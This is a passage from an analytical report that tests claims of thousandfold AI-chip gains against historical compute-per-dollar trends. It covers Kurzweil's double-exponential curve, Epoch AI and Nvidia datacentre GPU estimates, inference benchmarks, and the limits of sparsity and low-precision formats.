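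A thousandfold gain in five years would be about four times the largest five-year gain in any of these records, and more than 20 times the largest for complete computers. Both of those gains came from the 1980s and 1990s, and CPU progress has been far slower since.

### The argument that growth is speeding up

Comparing a claim with past rates assumes that the future will resemble the past. Some writers think that the growth rate itself rises over time, in which case even the fastest decade on record would give too low an estimate. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) plotted computer performance since 1900 on such a chart, saw the line bend upwards, and concluded that growth was faster than exponential.

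The best-known version belongs to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, who plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy throughout the twentieth century. His appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) fits the points with a double exponential, a curve whose exponent also grows exponentially:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

S is calculations per second per $1,000. The formula implies a doubling time for S of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.91 in 2023.

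Kurzweil also offers a mechanism. Suppose that compute per dollar is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about building computers, and that people use computers to add to this knowledge. Then W grows in proportion to itself:

dW/dt = kW, so W = W₀e^(kt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then supposes that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially too, as e^(ct), and that knowledge accumulates faster in proportion:

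dW/dt = k e^(ct) W, so W = W₀ exp[(k/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

The result is a double exponential. It depends on k staying constant, which means that a given amount of money and computing always improves chips by the same percentage. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, k falls, and higher spending may only maintain the old rate of improvement. The rising cost of chip factories may be a sign of this. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate that the cost of a factory doubles every three years.

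The historical part of the case is more persuasive. In *Transcending Moore's Law*, a venture capitalist's commentary on an updated version of the chart, Jurvetson (2009) explains that any one technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again as it matures. But each time a computing technology flattened, a new one took over: electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Someone in the 1950s who had studied only vacuum tubes would have forecast far too little progress. Jurvetson adds that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-run trend.

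A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, applies this argument to current forecasts. It fits a curve to Kurzweil's chart and gets a doubling time of about 0.93 years in 2023. Recent studies find a doubling time of two to three years. The post argues that this is because they cover only the era of graphics processors, so their results reflect the flattening of one S-curve rather than the whole trend. It predicts something like a 1,000-fold improvement in FLOP/s per dollar by 2030, compared with tenfold under a plain exponential.

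### How well the argument holds up

Nagy and colleagues provide the best statistical support for acceleration. They took six long data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, kept only the record-setting machines, and were able to reject a constant growth rate in all six series.

That result does not establish Kurzweil's curve. Nagy and colleagues compared a double exponential with a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date and with two ordinary exponentials joined at a single break. The joined exponentials scored best on five of the six series, after a penalty for their extra parameters, and the double exponential came third overall. The differences were too small to show which curve is right. The curves lie close together over the period with data but diverge widely afterwards, and Nagy and colleagues warn that a good fit to the past may not predict the future.

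The choice between them matters for forecasting. If growth sped up once, around 1944, then it was roughly exponential afterwards, and there is no reason to expect ever shorter doubling times. Nordhaus's data fit this reading reasonably well, apart from the acceleration in 1985. The evidence for a smooth curve depends heavily on machines built before 1945. Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data for these machines and found published performance estimates that differed by as much as a factor of three. Moravec estimates that calculation was a thousand times as fast as manual methods by 1940, whereas in Nordhaus's data the best machines before the war were 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

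Kurzweil's data are hard to check. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the list of sources for the chart, includes books, magazine articles, hobbyists' web pages and one site that requires a password. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, could not find the sources for a later version of the chart that runs to 2010, or learn whether Kurzweil had adjusted it for inflation. In their own data, computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. They also note that Kurzweil's 2005 book projected steady growth in clock speeds to 2016, although that trend had broken down in 2004.

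The LessWrong post claims that, at any point in the past century, a plain exponential forecast for the next decade would have been too low. Nordhaus's table contradicts this for the years since 1945. Growth slowed from one decade to the next in four of five cases, although some of the differences are small. A forecaster in 1975 who extended the previous decade's rate would have expected a 38-fold gain by 1985, but the actual gain was about 9-fold. In the one exception, the same method in 1985 would have predicted a 9-fold gain over the next decade, but the actual gain was about 1,700-fold. Surprises as large as the one the post predicts have happened, but not regularly enough to count on.

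The figure of 1,000x by 2030 doesn't follow from the fitted curve either. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives about 185x, and Kurzweil's formula, in which the doubling time shrinks, gives 260x. When a commenter asked where the 1,000 came from, the post's author replied that the curve was "simply an eyeballed" fit and that the gain would probably be no lower than 100x. A gain of 100x in seven years requires doubling every 1.05 years, while 1,000x requires doubling every 0.7 years.

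The post also mixes speeds measured at different numerical precisions. Its main example, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, does 21.5 trillion FLOP/s at FP32, but the post's table labels this figure FP8. The table lists it beside the H100's peak at true FP8, with sparsity included. A commenter objected that these speeds come from different kinds of arithmetic unit and cannot be compared. Kurzweil's chart adds to the problem, because a "calculation" on a 1940s machine and an 8-bit multiplication on a modern chip are very different amounts of work.

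Keeping the precision fixed gives a much lower rate. A comment under Jurvetson's post puts Nvidia's GTX Titan X of 2016 "perfectly on the line", with 11 trillion FLOP/s for $1,200. The LessWrong post says the same of the RX 7600 in 2023, at $270. Between the two cards, FP32 FLOP/s per dollar rose 8.7-fold in seven years without adjusting for inflation, which is a doubling time of 2.2 years. Kurzweil's formula gives a rise of about 165-fold over those years. Both cards can look on trend only because the chart spans so many powers of ten that a tenfold error is hard to see.

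Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. The RX 7600 provided about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000 at FP32. By a commenter's figures, Nvidia's RTX 4090 provided 661 trillion FLOP/s at FP8 without sparsity for $1,600, or 4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, which is still short of the forecast by a factor of 24.

The years since the post are a better test of the curve, because nobody could have fitted it to them. Doubling every 0.93 years from 2023 would have given at least a ninefold gain by 2026, and Kurzweil's formula gives tenfold. At the 49% a year that Epoch AI measures for AI chips, the actual gain was about 3.3-fold. Three years is a short test, and a new technology could still restore the trend. But the curve overestimated the gain over these years by a factor of about three, which leaves its forecast for 2030 unsupported.

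A former chip designer who commented on the post had already seen signs of slowing. On the Wikipedia list that AI Impacts distrusts, the first hundredfold gain after 1997 took six years, the next took nine and the one after that took eleven. Over five years, those rates would give gains of 46x, 13x and 8x. Another commenter raised the physical limits on transistors, which would eventually slow any such trend.

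The post's author answered the physical objections by pointing out that price also matters and could fall quickly as production expands. One commenter noted reports that profit made up 80 to 90% of the price of Nvidia's best chips, so competition might cut prices tenfold. Such a cut is possible but can happen only once, and combined with five years of growth at 49% a year, it would give an improvement of about 73x.

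These objections weaken the idea of successive S-curves less than they weaken the double exponential. Computing did move to a new kind of chip, the graphics processor, when CPU gains flattened. Coyle and Hampton estimate that graphics processors gained 2.6x per five years in 2015–22, while CPUs gained only 1.2x. But they also find that graphics processors had been improving twice as fast before 2015. The move to graphics processors kept growth going but did not bring back the pace of the 1990s.

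A claim of 1,000x in five years is doubtful even if Kurzweil's formula is right. For 2020 to 2025, the period of Koduri's claim, the formula gives 44x. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but the first five-year period in which it gives a thousandfold gain begins in about 2069.

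## The record for graphics processors and AI chips since 2006

Graphics processors have been able to run general programs only since the mid-2000s, so their record covers about 20 years. That is short compared with Nordhaus's record, but these are the chips that AI runs on. Estimates of how fast their compute per dollar has grown range from about 26% to 49% a year, or from threefold to sevenfold in five years. Much of the spread comes from researchers counting different chips and measuring them at different precisions.

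### Launch prices since 2006

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two older collections into a dataset of 470 graphics processors, including gaming cards, that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Its researchers divided each processor's peak FP32 speed by its price and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years), which is about a fourfold gain in five years.

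The researchers also looked at the hardware that AI laboratories used. They identified 42 GPUs from 75 papers on milestone AI models, and 26 of those GPUs were in the dataset. FLOP/s per dollar for those 26 doubled every 2.07 years. The interval is wide, 1.54 to 3.13 years, because there are so few chips, and it includes the figure for the full dataset. The faster rate may also reflect growing budgets. A laboratory that bought mid-range cards in 2012 and the best available in 2020 would have seen its hardware improve faster than any product line did.

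For the cards that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. The average card improved faster and was catching up with them.

Before this study, estimates of the doubling time for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, or improvements of 10x to 2x in five years. Epoch AI found problems in the work behind the fastest estimate, and the researchers responsible corrected them. Another fast estimate, 1.8 years for one kind of FP16 arithmetic, was based on nine data points. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had spoken of a 25-fold improvement in GPU performance every five years. In the 470-chip dataset, performance rose about 4.5-fold in five years, without adjusting for price.

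Emanuele Del Sozzo and three colleagues studied a narrower set of chips in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They collected specifications for 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They left out other chips because a broad collection gives a rarely used device as much weight as one that dominates the market. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years at FP16 and every 1.67 years at FP32. Memory improved much more slowly, with capacity doubling every 3.3 years and bandwidth every 3.4. Launch prices doubled every five years.

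Higher prices offset part of the gain in speed. FP16 speed grew 62% a year and prices 15%, so performance per dollar should have grown about 41% a year (1.62/1.15 ≈ 1.41). Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated this growth directly from the chips with known prices and got 41% a year at FP16, which doubles performance per dollar every 2.0 years, and 31% at FP32, which doubles it every 2.5 years. They had to drop about a third of the chips because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its best products.

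The estimates for FP32 agree closely. Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years is growth of 33% a year, and a later Epoch AI study that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite puts it at 30%. They also cite work by Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a given FP32 speed fell 24% a year, so a dollar bought 1/0.76 times as much each year, or 32% more. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these researchers drew some of their prices from the same online databases. Still, 30 to 33% a year is a fairly firm figure for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and amounts to about 4x in five years.

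The disagreement is over FP16, where Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate growth of 41% a year and the later Epoch AI study estimates 30%. In 2017 Nvidia began adding Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the Tensor Core speed for every chip that has them, because these circuits take up space on the chip that ordinary circuits could use. Epoch AI calculated separate trends for the two kinds of circuit, so neither trend includes the jump in speed from ordinary circuits to Tensor Cores.

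That jump, together with Nvidia's first hardware support for FP16 a year earlier, raised FP16 speed by about a factor of ten. A tenfold gain spread over 18 years equals nearly 14% a year, more than enough to explain the difference between the two estimates. Customers did get this improvement, so it belongs in a history of what a dollar bought. But a forecaster who extends the 41% trend assumes that designers will find more improvements of that size.

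### What the average dollar bought

A trend through launch prices counts each model once, whether it sold a thousand units or a million. In August 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that gives more weight to the chips people bought. It covers 24 accelerators and the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter,

performance per dollar = Σ(TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ(priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

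Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in bit-operations per second, a measure that US export rules also use. Performance per dollar for a quarter is the total TPP of all chips sold divided by the total spent on them, in 2025 dollars. This equals the average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of spending.

In the last quarter of 2024, for example, H100s and the closely related H200s took 51% of spending. Their performance per dollar was 0.90, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price is 1. Another 20% went to the GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, at 1.72. The remaining 29% went to other chips, which averaged 1.67. The quarter's figure is therefore

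0.51 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 1.72 + 0.29 × 1.67 ≈ 1.29

The same calculation for other quarters shows how uneven progress was.

| Quarter | H100 and H200 share of spending | Blackwell share | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q3 2023 | 70% | 0% | 0.87 |
| Q3 2024 | 71% | 0% | 1.03 |
| Q4 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.3 |

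A line fitted to all twelve quarters rises 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, but growth was uneven. The average grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Extending the flat stretch for five years would have given a forecast of 1.3x, compared with 32x for the steep one. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower rate for the whole period than the fitted line does, because the average rose about 2.5 times between them, or 40% a year.

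Compute per dollar rose 37-fold from the P100 of 2016 to the GB300 of 2025. This longer comparison also gives 49% a year, which supports the higher figure.

But that gain depends on FP4. Counting bit-operations cancels the effect of a shorter format only if halving the bits doubles the speed. The B300, which uses the same silicon as the GB300, is about three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, with 14,000 trillion FLOP/s against 4,500 trillion, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. In bit-operations, the B300 is 184 times as fast as the P100 at FP4 and 118 times as fast at FP8 or FP16. Dividing 118 by the 5.5-fold rise in price gives a 21-fold gain per dollar, or 41% a year. That equals the FP16 estimate from launch prices, though the match is partly luck because Del Sozzo and colleagues do not adjust for inflation.

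Google's and Amazon's AI chips had no sale price in the years covered, because the two companies used them themselves or rented them out. Epoch AI instead uses an estimate of what each company pays its manufacturing partners, based on the cost of the parts and the partner's margin. Nvidia's prices also include Nvidia's own, much larger margin, so the comparison favors Google and Amazon. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 at the end of 2025 and Nvidia's GB300 scored 2.3. If Google charged outside customers three times its own cost, the v6e would score just under 2.0, below the GB300.

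The choice has had little effect on the trend so far. Leaving out the v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the average for the last quarter by about 6%. The choice could matter more in future, because moving a tenth of all spending from the GB300 to the v6e would raise the average by 15% without any chip getting better. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to customers, and those sales will have market prices.

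### What peak speed misses

All these estimates use peak speed, and few programs come close to it. In the launch-price data, memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 8% a year, or about 1.5x in five years. A program that spent all its time waiting for memory would have gained that much performance per dollar, while the gain on the specification sheets was five times as large.

Serving many users at once avoids some of this waiting. To produce each token, a chip must read the language model's weights, the numbers that define it, and the request's stored context. The chip can read the weights once and use them for every request in progress, so each request costs less when more of them fit in memory. If the weights take up 60 gigabytes, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has 20 left for requests, and one with 140 has 80 left. The second chip can hold four times as many requests with less than twice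 the memory.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The index models AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps and build up a long context. According to a Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, it assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in storage and adds about 1,000 new ones. The index estimates how many such requests a chip can handle at the same time, and its estimate for a GB300 is 8 times that for an H200.

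The gain over the H100 is even larger. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index rates a GB300 at roughly 25 H100s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the GB300's gains over the two chips imply that better memory alone tripled capacity on this workload. Links between chips also matter, as GB300s in linked groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight.

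These gains far exceed the trend in peak performance per dollar. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. It would therefore do about 15 times as much work per dollar on the index's workload, but only 2.3 times as much measured by peak bit-operations. The two chips came out three years apart, and the same pace over five years would give a gain of about 90x on that workload.

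But the pace has already slowed. On the index, the next chip, the VR200 from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, scores about 2.2 times as high as the GB300, before accounting for any difference in price. The gain from the H100 to Blackwell was probably unusually large because long contexts fitted badly on the older chips. Once they fit well, adding memory helps only in proportion to the amount added.

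The index also estimates what hardware could do. When Epoch AI checked it against the Kimi K3 language model running on GB300s, actual throughput was about half the predicted level. Few people ran agents with such long contexts when the H100 appeared in 2022, so the comparison tests an old chip on a workload its designers did not have in mind.

Other tests give very different ratios for the same chips. Nvidia reports that in a benchmark called AgentPerf, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4, a ratio of 41, compared with 8 in the index. Because the H200 supported so few agents, a small improvement in its software would change the ratio a lot. If it could support 2.8 agents, the ratio would halve. Nexithon Technologies quotes guidance from Amazon's cloud business that the H200 has only about 9% more throughput than the H100, whereas the index implies three times the H100's throughput.

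A machine's delivered speed depends on how many requests it serves at once. Nexithon Technologies reports that in a November 2026 test, Nvidia's 72-chip Vera Rubin system produced 804 tokens a second with five simultaneous requests and 48,929 with 1,536. The heavier load raised the total but cut each user's speed from 161 tokens a second to 32. AMD's 4.2-fold figure for the MI350P came from the most favourable point on a similar curve of total speed against speed per user.

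The effect also appears in the world's stock of chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with sales data for all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Capacity to run agents was 4.6 times as high as a year earlier, and peak 8-bit speed was 2.6 times as high. Dividing the first figure by the second removes the effect of buying more chips, and shows that the stock could serve about 1.8 times as many agents per unit of peak speed as the year before.

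### Prices that move the wrong way

Compute per dollar can stall or fall even as chips improve. Launch prices provide the clearest long-run evidence. Across all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, rising launch prices offset a little over a quarter of the growth in FP16 speed, measured on a logarithmic scale. For the fastest GPU of each year, they offset nearly two fifths, because its price rose 23% a year.

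A new generation is sometimes worse value for a particular buyer. The GB300 offers about 32% more bit-operations per dollar than the GB200 because it is faster at FP4, but at FP8 the B300 is no faster than the B200. If the same holds for the GB versions, someone who runs only FP8 gets over 10% less peak speed per dollar from the newer chip. The newer chip does have more memory (270 gigabytes on the B300, 192 on the B200), which may be worth the price for agents and worth little for other work.

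The average can also fall because people change what they buy. Between the first and third quarters of 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 6% less performance, although no chip had become slower or more expensive. Buyers were spending a larger share of their money on the H100, which scored 0.8 at the time, and a smaller share on chips with higher scores, such as Google's.

Government policy has had a larger effect on buyers in China. US export rules kept Nvidia from selling them its best products, so it offered the H20, which has about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Customers still spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 gave American buyers 5.2 times as much performance per dollar as the H20 gave Chinese buyers. When the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia export the H200, the gap fell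 to 2.6 times. That rule change could double Chinese buyers' compute per dollar without any new technology. The US government also takes a 25% fee on these sales, and if Nvidia added all of it to the price, the gain would be about 1.6 times.

Memory prices can also slow the growth of compute per dollar, since an accelerator needs a lot of memory and the cost of that memory depends on a separate market. For example, if the $5,000 of memory in a $30,000 chip doubles in price and the manufacturer passes on the increase, the chip costs $35,000 and compute per dollar is 14% lower than it would otherwise be. In a year when compute per dollar would have grown 49%, it grows 28%.

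Rents can change faster than purchase prices because owners can reset them with each new contract. If the rent for an H100 rises from $2.00 to $2.50 an hour, the customer gets 20% less computing per dollar from the same chip.

The 49% estimate would miss most such changes. It uses purchase prices, and only the H100 line has a price that varies from year to year. The series also stops at the end of 2025, so it excludes price changes in 2026.

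### Five-year gains at current trends

Each estimate of yearly growth implies a five-year gain if the trend continues.

| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022, best value each month | FP32, 57 GPUs | 26% | 3.2x |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP32, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 31% | 3.9x |
| Epoch AI, 2022, all | FP32, 470 GPUs | 33% | 4.1x |
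| Epoch AI, 2022, used for AI | FP32, 26 GPUs | 40% | 5.3x |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP16, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 41% | 5.5x |
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | Bit-operations, chips sold in 2023–25 | 49% | 7.3x |

The last row is the best starting point for a forecast about AI chips, because it is the most recent and reflects what people bought. Its 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year gives

1.36⁵ ≈ 4.7 and 1.66⁵ ≈ 12.6

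or about 5x to 13x in five years. This range covers peak bit-operations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price, averaged over all the chips sold. It allows for uncertainty about the slope of the recent trend and assumes that the trend itself continues.

The true uncertainty is somewhat wider than this interval, which Epoch AI calculated by randomly resampling the twelve quarters many times and fitting a new line each time. Neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips, so they provide less evidence than twelve independent observations would. The period also includes only one full change of generation, from the H100 to Blackwell. If the next change brings a smaller gain or a higher price, growth could fall back towards the 4x to 5.5x of the longer record.

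Gains on a particular workload can exceed 13x, like the modelled 15-fold gain for agents in three years. Renters or buyers in a shortage may get less than 5x. A thousandfold gain in peak performance per dollar in five years would be about 80 times the top of the range, 13x.

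## Breaking a claimed gain into its sources

A growth rate shows how unusual a claim is, but not where the gain would come from. To find that out, a forecaster can write the claimed multiple as a product of named factors,

claimed gain = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × …

and then ask four questions about each one. Would a customer running a real program get this gain? Would it be as large without the others? Can engineers do the same thing again? Does it improve what the buyer is paying for? If a company names no factors, the forecaster can fill in likely ones and see how much is left to explain, as with the number of chips in AMD's rack.

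### Nvidia's thousandfold decade

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave an unusually clear breakdown in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference. He charted how fast a single Nvidia chip could do the arithmetic for inference, which means running a trained model. Speed rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100, a factor of 1,015. He attributed the gain to four sources.

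| Source | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16x | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 37% |
| Newer manufacturing | 2.5x | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 10% |
| Product | 1,000x | 100% |

The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers and the H100 with 8-bit ones. Multiplying the shorter numbers takes about a sixteenth of the work, because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication on paper. Two 32-bit numbers need 32 × 32 = 1,024 of these small steps, and two 8-bit numbers need 64. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, a 32-bit whole-number multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one uses 0.2, which is a similar ratio. For adding numbers or moving them around the chip, the saving is only about a factor of four.

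Complex instructions cut the cost of telling the chip what to do. Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules. One multiplication and addition at FP16 takes 1.5, so the overhead used to be 20 times the useful work. Tensor Cores can multiply two four-by-four blocks of numbers and add the result to a third in a single instruction. This instruction does 64 multiply-and-adds for 110 picojoules, and the chip pays the overhead only once. The energy for each multiply-and-add fell from

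1.5 + 30 = 31.5 picojoules to (110 + 30)/64 ≈ 2.2 picojoules

That is a 14-fold saving, close to Dally's 12.5x.

Manufacturing contributed much less than the process names suggest. Nvidia moved from a "28-nanometre" process to a "5-nanometre" one, and Dally credits the move with a 2.5x gain, judging by performance per watt. The last factor, sparsity, comes from skipping multiplications by zero.

The four gains multiply to 1,000, but so would other splits. The Next Platform, a trade publication, divides the total into 4x from precision, 100x from architecture and 2.5x from manufacturing. It counts only the drop from 32 bits to 8 as precision and puts Dally's other factor of four under architecture, with the instructions and sparsity (4 × 12.5 × 2 = 100). A reader who saw only this split would be much less concerned that few bits are left to cut.

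A gain can be split into factors in more than one way, because the factors depend on one another. By Dally's figures, a multiply-and-add takes 4.6 picojoules at FP32 and 1.5 at FP16. With the old instructions, switching to FP16 would have cut the total energy per operation only from 34.6 to 31.5 picojoules, or 9%, because nearly all the energy went on overhead. With Nvidia's block instruction, which has much less overhead, the same switch cuts the total from about 5.1 to 2.2 picojoules, a factor of 2.3.

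The thousandfold gain also took ten years, and the same pace gives 32x in five. It measures performance without accounting for price. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the price of Nvidia's fastest chips rose by about 23% a year, a trend that compounds to nearly eightfold in a decade. Adjusting for price, sparsity and precision leaves a much smaller gain.

| Measure | Gain in ten years | Same pace for five years |
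|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, as Dally charted it | 1,000x | 32x |
| Per dollar | 130x | 11x |
| Per dollar, without sparsity | 65x | 8x |
| Per dollar, without sparsity, in bit-operations | 16x | 4x |

The third row is fairest for someone who can use 8-bit numbers, and the fourth for someone who can't. The figures are rough because they apply a long-run price trend to two particular chips.

### What the same factors can still give

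In a 2026 lecture in Singapore, available as a transcript under the title *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally extended the breakdown to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The total is now 5,000x in 12 years. Number formats have gone from 16x to 32x and manufacturing from 2.5x to 3x. Sparsity is still 2x, and a new factor of 2x comes from putting two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. That leaves about 13x for instructions, practically what it was in 2023. The step from the H100 to Blackwell was therefore

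2 (formats) × 1.2 (manufacturing) × 2 (dies) = 4.8x

with almost nothing new from instructions or sparsity.

Changes to instructions can add little more efficiency. Dally puts instruction overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so eliminating it would make them only about 1.1 times as efficient. Manufacturing is still improving, but a 2.5x gain over ten years is equivalent to about 1.6x over five. Dally expects diminishing returns from manufacturing, according to NUS (2026), the university's report of the lecture.

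Sparsity fails the first question for many customers. To use it, a model's developer has to set two of every four weights to zero and then retrain the model so that the remaining weights compensate. Dally told the Hot Chips audience that half or more of the neurons can be removed without any loss of accuracy, but only "for some networks" (StatNano 2023, reprinting an IEEE Spectrum article). Del Sozzo and colleagues treat sparsity as dependent on the data and estimate separate trends with and without it. US export rules exclude it from their measure of a chip's performance.

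The gain from sparsity is also hard to extend. Dally spent four or five years looking for a way to make hardware benefit from zeros wherever they fell. One of his research chips multiplied only the non-zero numbers, but then had to sort the results into the right places in memory, which added a lot of overhead. The fixed pattern of two zeros in every four weights finally worked. Another doubling would need models that still perform well with three of every four weights set to zero, or a similar technique for the values that pass between layers of the network.

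The second die doubles the speed, but customers pay for twice the silicon. Dally said Nvidia had "kind of cheated a little bit" and that the 5,000x is really 2,500x. Each Blackwell die is about as large as the manufacturing equipment can make, so Nvidia added silicon instead of splitting one large die into two small ones, which can save money because a defect then ruins less silicon. The faster link between the dies adds some value because a program can treat them as one chip, but most of the 2x doesn't improve compute per dollar.

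### Four bits and below

Number formats gave the largest gain and are the closest to a hard limit. Dally's 16x by 2023 came from two halvings that gave 4x each, but the next halving, from 8 bits to 4, added only 2x. Only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1.

In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that stretches or shrinks the block to fit the data. Including the scale factor, each number takes an average of 4.5 bits.

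A finished model loses little accuracy when run this way. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares one Nvidia model at 16-bit and 4-bit precision. The model fixed 52.2% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified at both precisions. At 4 bits, its score fell from 76.5% to 75.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 24.4% to 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. The 4-bit version did better on a few tests.

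Low precision is riskier in training because small rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens. For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, once at 4 bits and once at 8. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended a little over 1.5% higher. The two models scored almost the same on a broad knowledge test (62.58% at 4 bits and 62.62% at 8), but on coding the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%. Nvidia suspects that noise in the tests caused part of the coding difference.

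Nvidia has since trained a far larger model, with 550 billion weights, on 20 trillion tokens in the same format. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how engineers checked the model without a second full run. At three points they made a copy, trained it at 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens, and compared its loss with the original's. The gap averaged less than 0.4%.

Neither model used 4 bits throughout. Nvidia kept about 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, and several other sensitive parts at higher precision. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better recipe could remove the need for these exceptions. With every layer at 4 bits, an 8-billion-weight model broke down after about 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of layers at 16 bits, it finished a trillion-token run with a loss less than 1.2% above that of the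 16-bit version. The paper also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short demonstration of a new format is weak evidence that it will work at scale.

The exceptions use up part of the gain. On Nvidia's GB200, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit and 4-bit is four times as fast. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, the rest of the run speeds up and the total time becomes

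0.15 + 0.85/4 ≈ 0.36

of the time at 16 bits. Training entirely at 8 bits would take 0.5, so moving to 4 bits makes training about 1.4 times as fast instead of twice. Keeping the exceptions at 8 bits, which Nvidia also considers workable, raises this to 1.7 times.

Below 4 bits, the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small models whose weights had three possible values, or about 1.6 bits each. The training text consisted of invented biographies, so they could count how many facts each model had stored. Their largest model, with 50 million weights, stored 6% as many facts as a 16-bit model of the same size, and the size of this shortfall was hard to tell from the model's loss.

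But much of the damage was avoidable. The models learned the facts, then forgot them while the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) was in a certain range. A different learning-rate schedule raised the number of facts stored 4.3-fold, to about a quarter of the 16-bit level. Paudel and Sheshappanavar had also given the models more facts than they could hold. With fewer facts to learn, the 50-million-weight model kept 78%. These results don't predict how models ten thousand times larger would behave, but they do suggest that standard tests can miss the damage caused by very short formats.

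Models that use short number formats can also need more training. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites a comparison of models with up to 8 billion weights, in which those at 2 bits or fewer needed more tokens to reach their best performance. If a 2-bit chip were twice as fast but the model needed 50% more tokens, training would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

Dally is more optimistic. He told the Singapore audience that formats could go "quite a bit less than four bits", and that clever coding can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. Such coding reduces the data a chip must move, though it doesn't by itself make multiplication more efficient. He also said the next step would be harder than the earlier ones.

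A generous estimate for the next five years might allow 4x from going to 2 bits, 2x from more sparsity, 1.1x from instructions and 1.6x from manufacturing:

4 × 2 × 1.1 × 1.6 ≈ 14x

If formats contribute 2x, which fits the last halving better, the product is 7x. That roughly matches the recent trend in compute per dollar, although this calculation leaves out price. A thousandfold claim would need another factor of at least 70, and the person making it should be able to say what that factor is.

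### Huang's law

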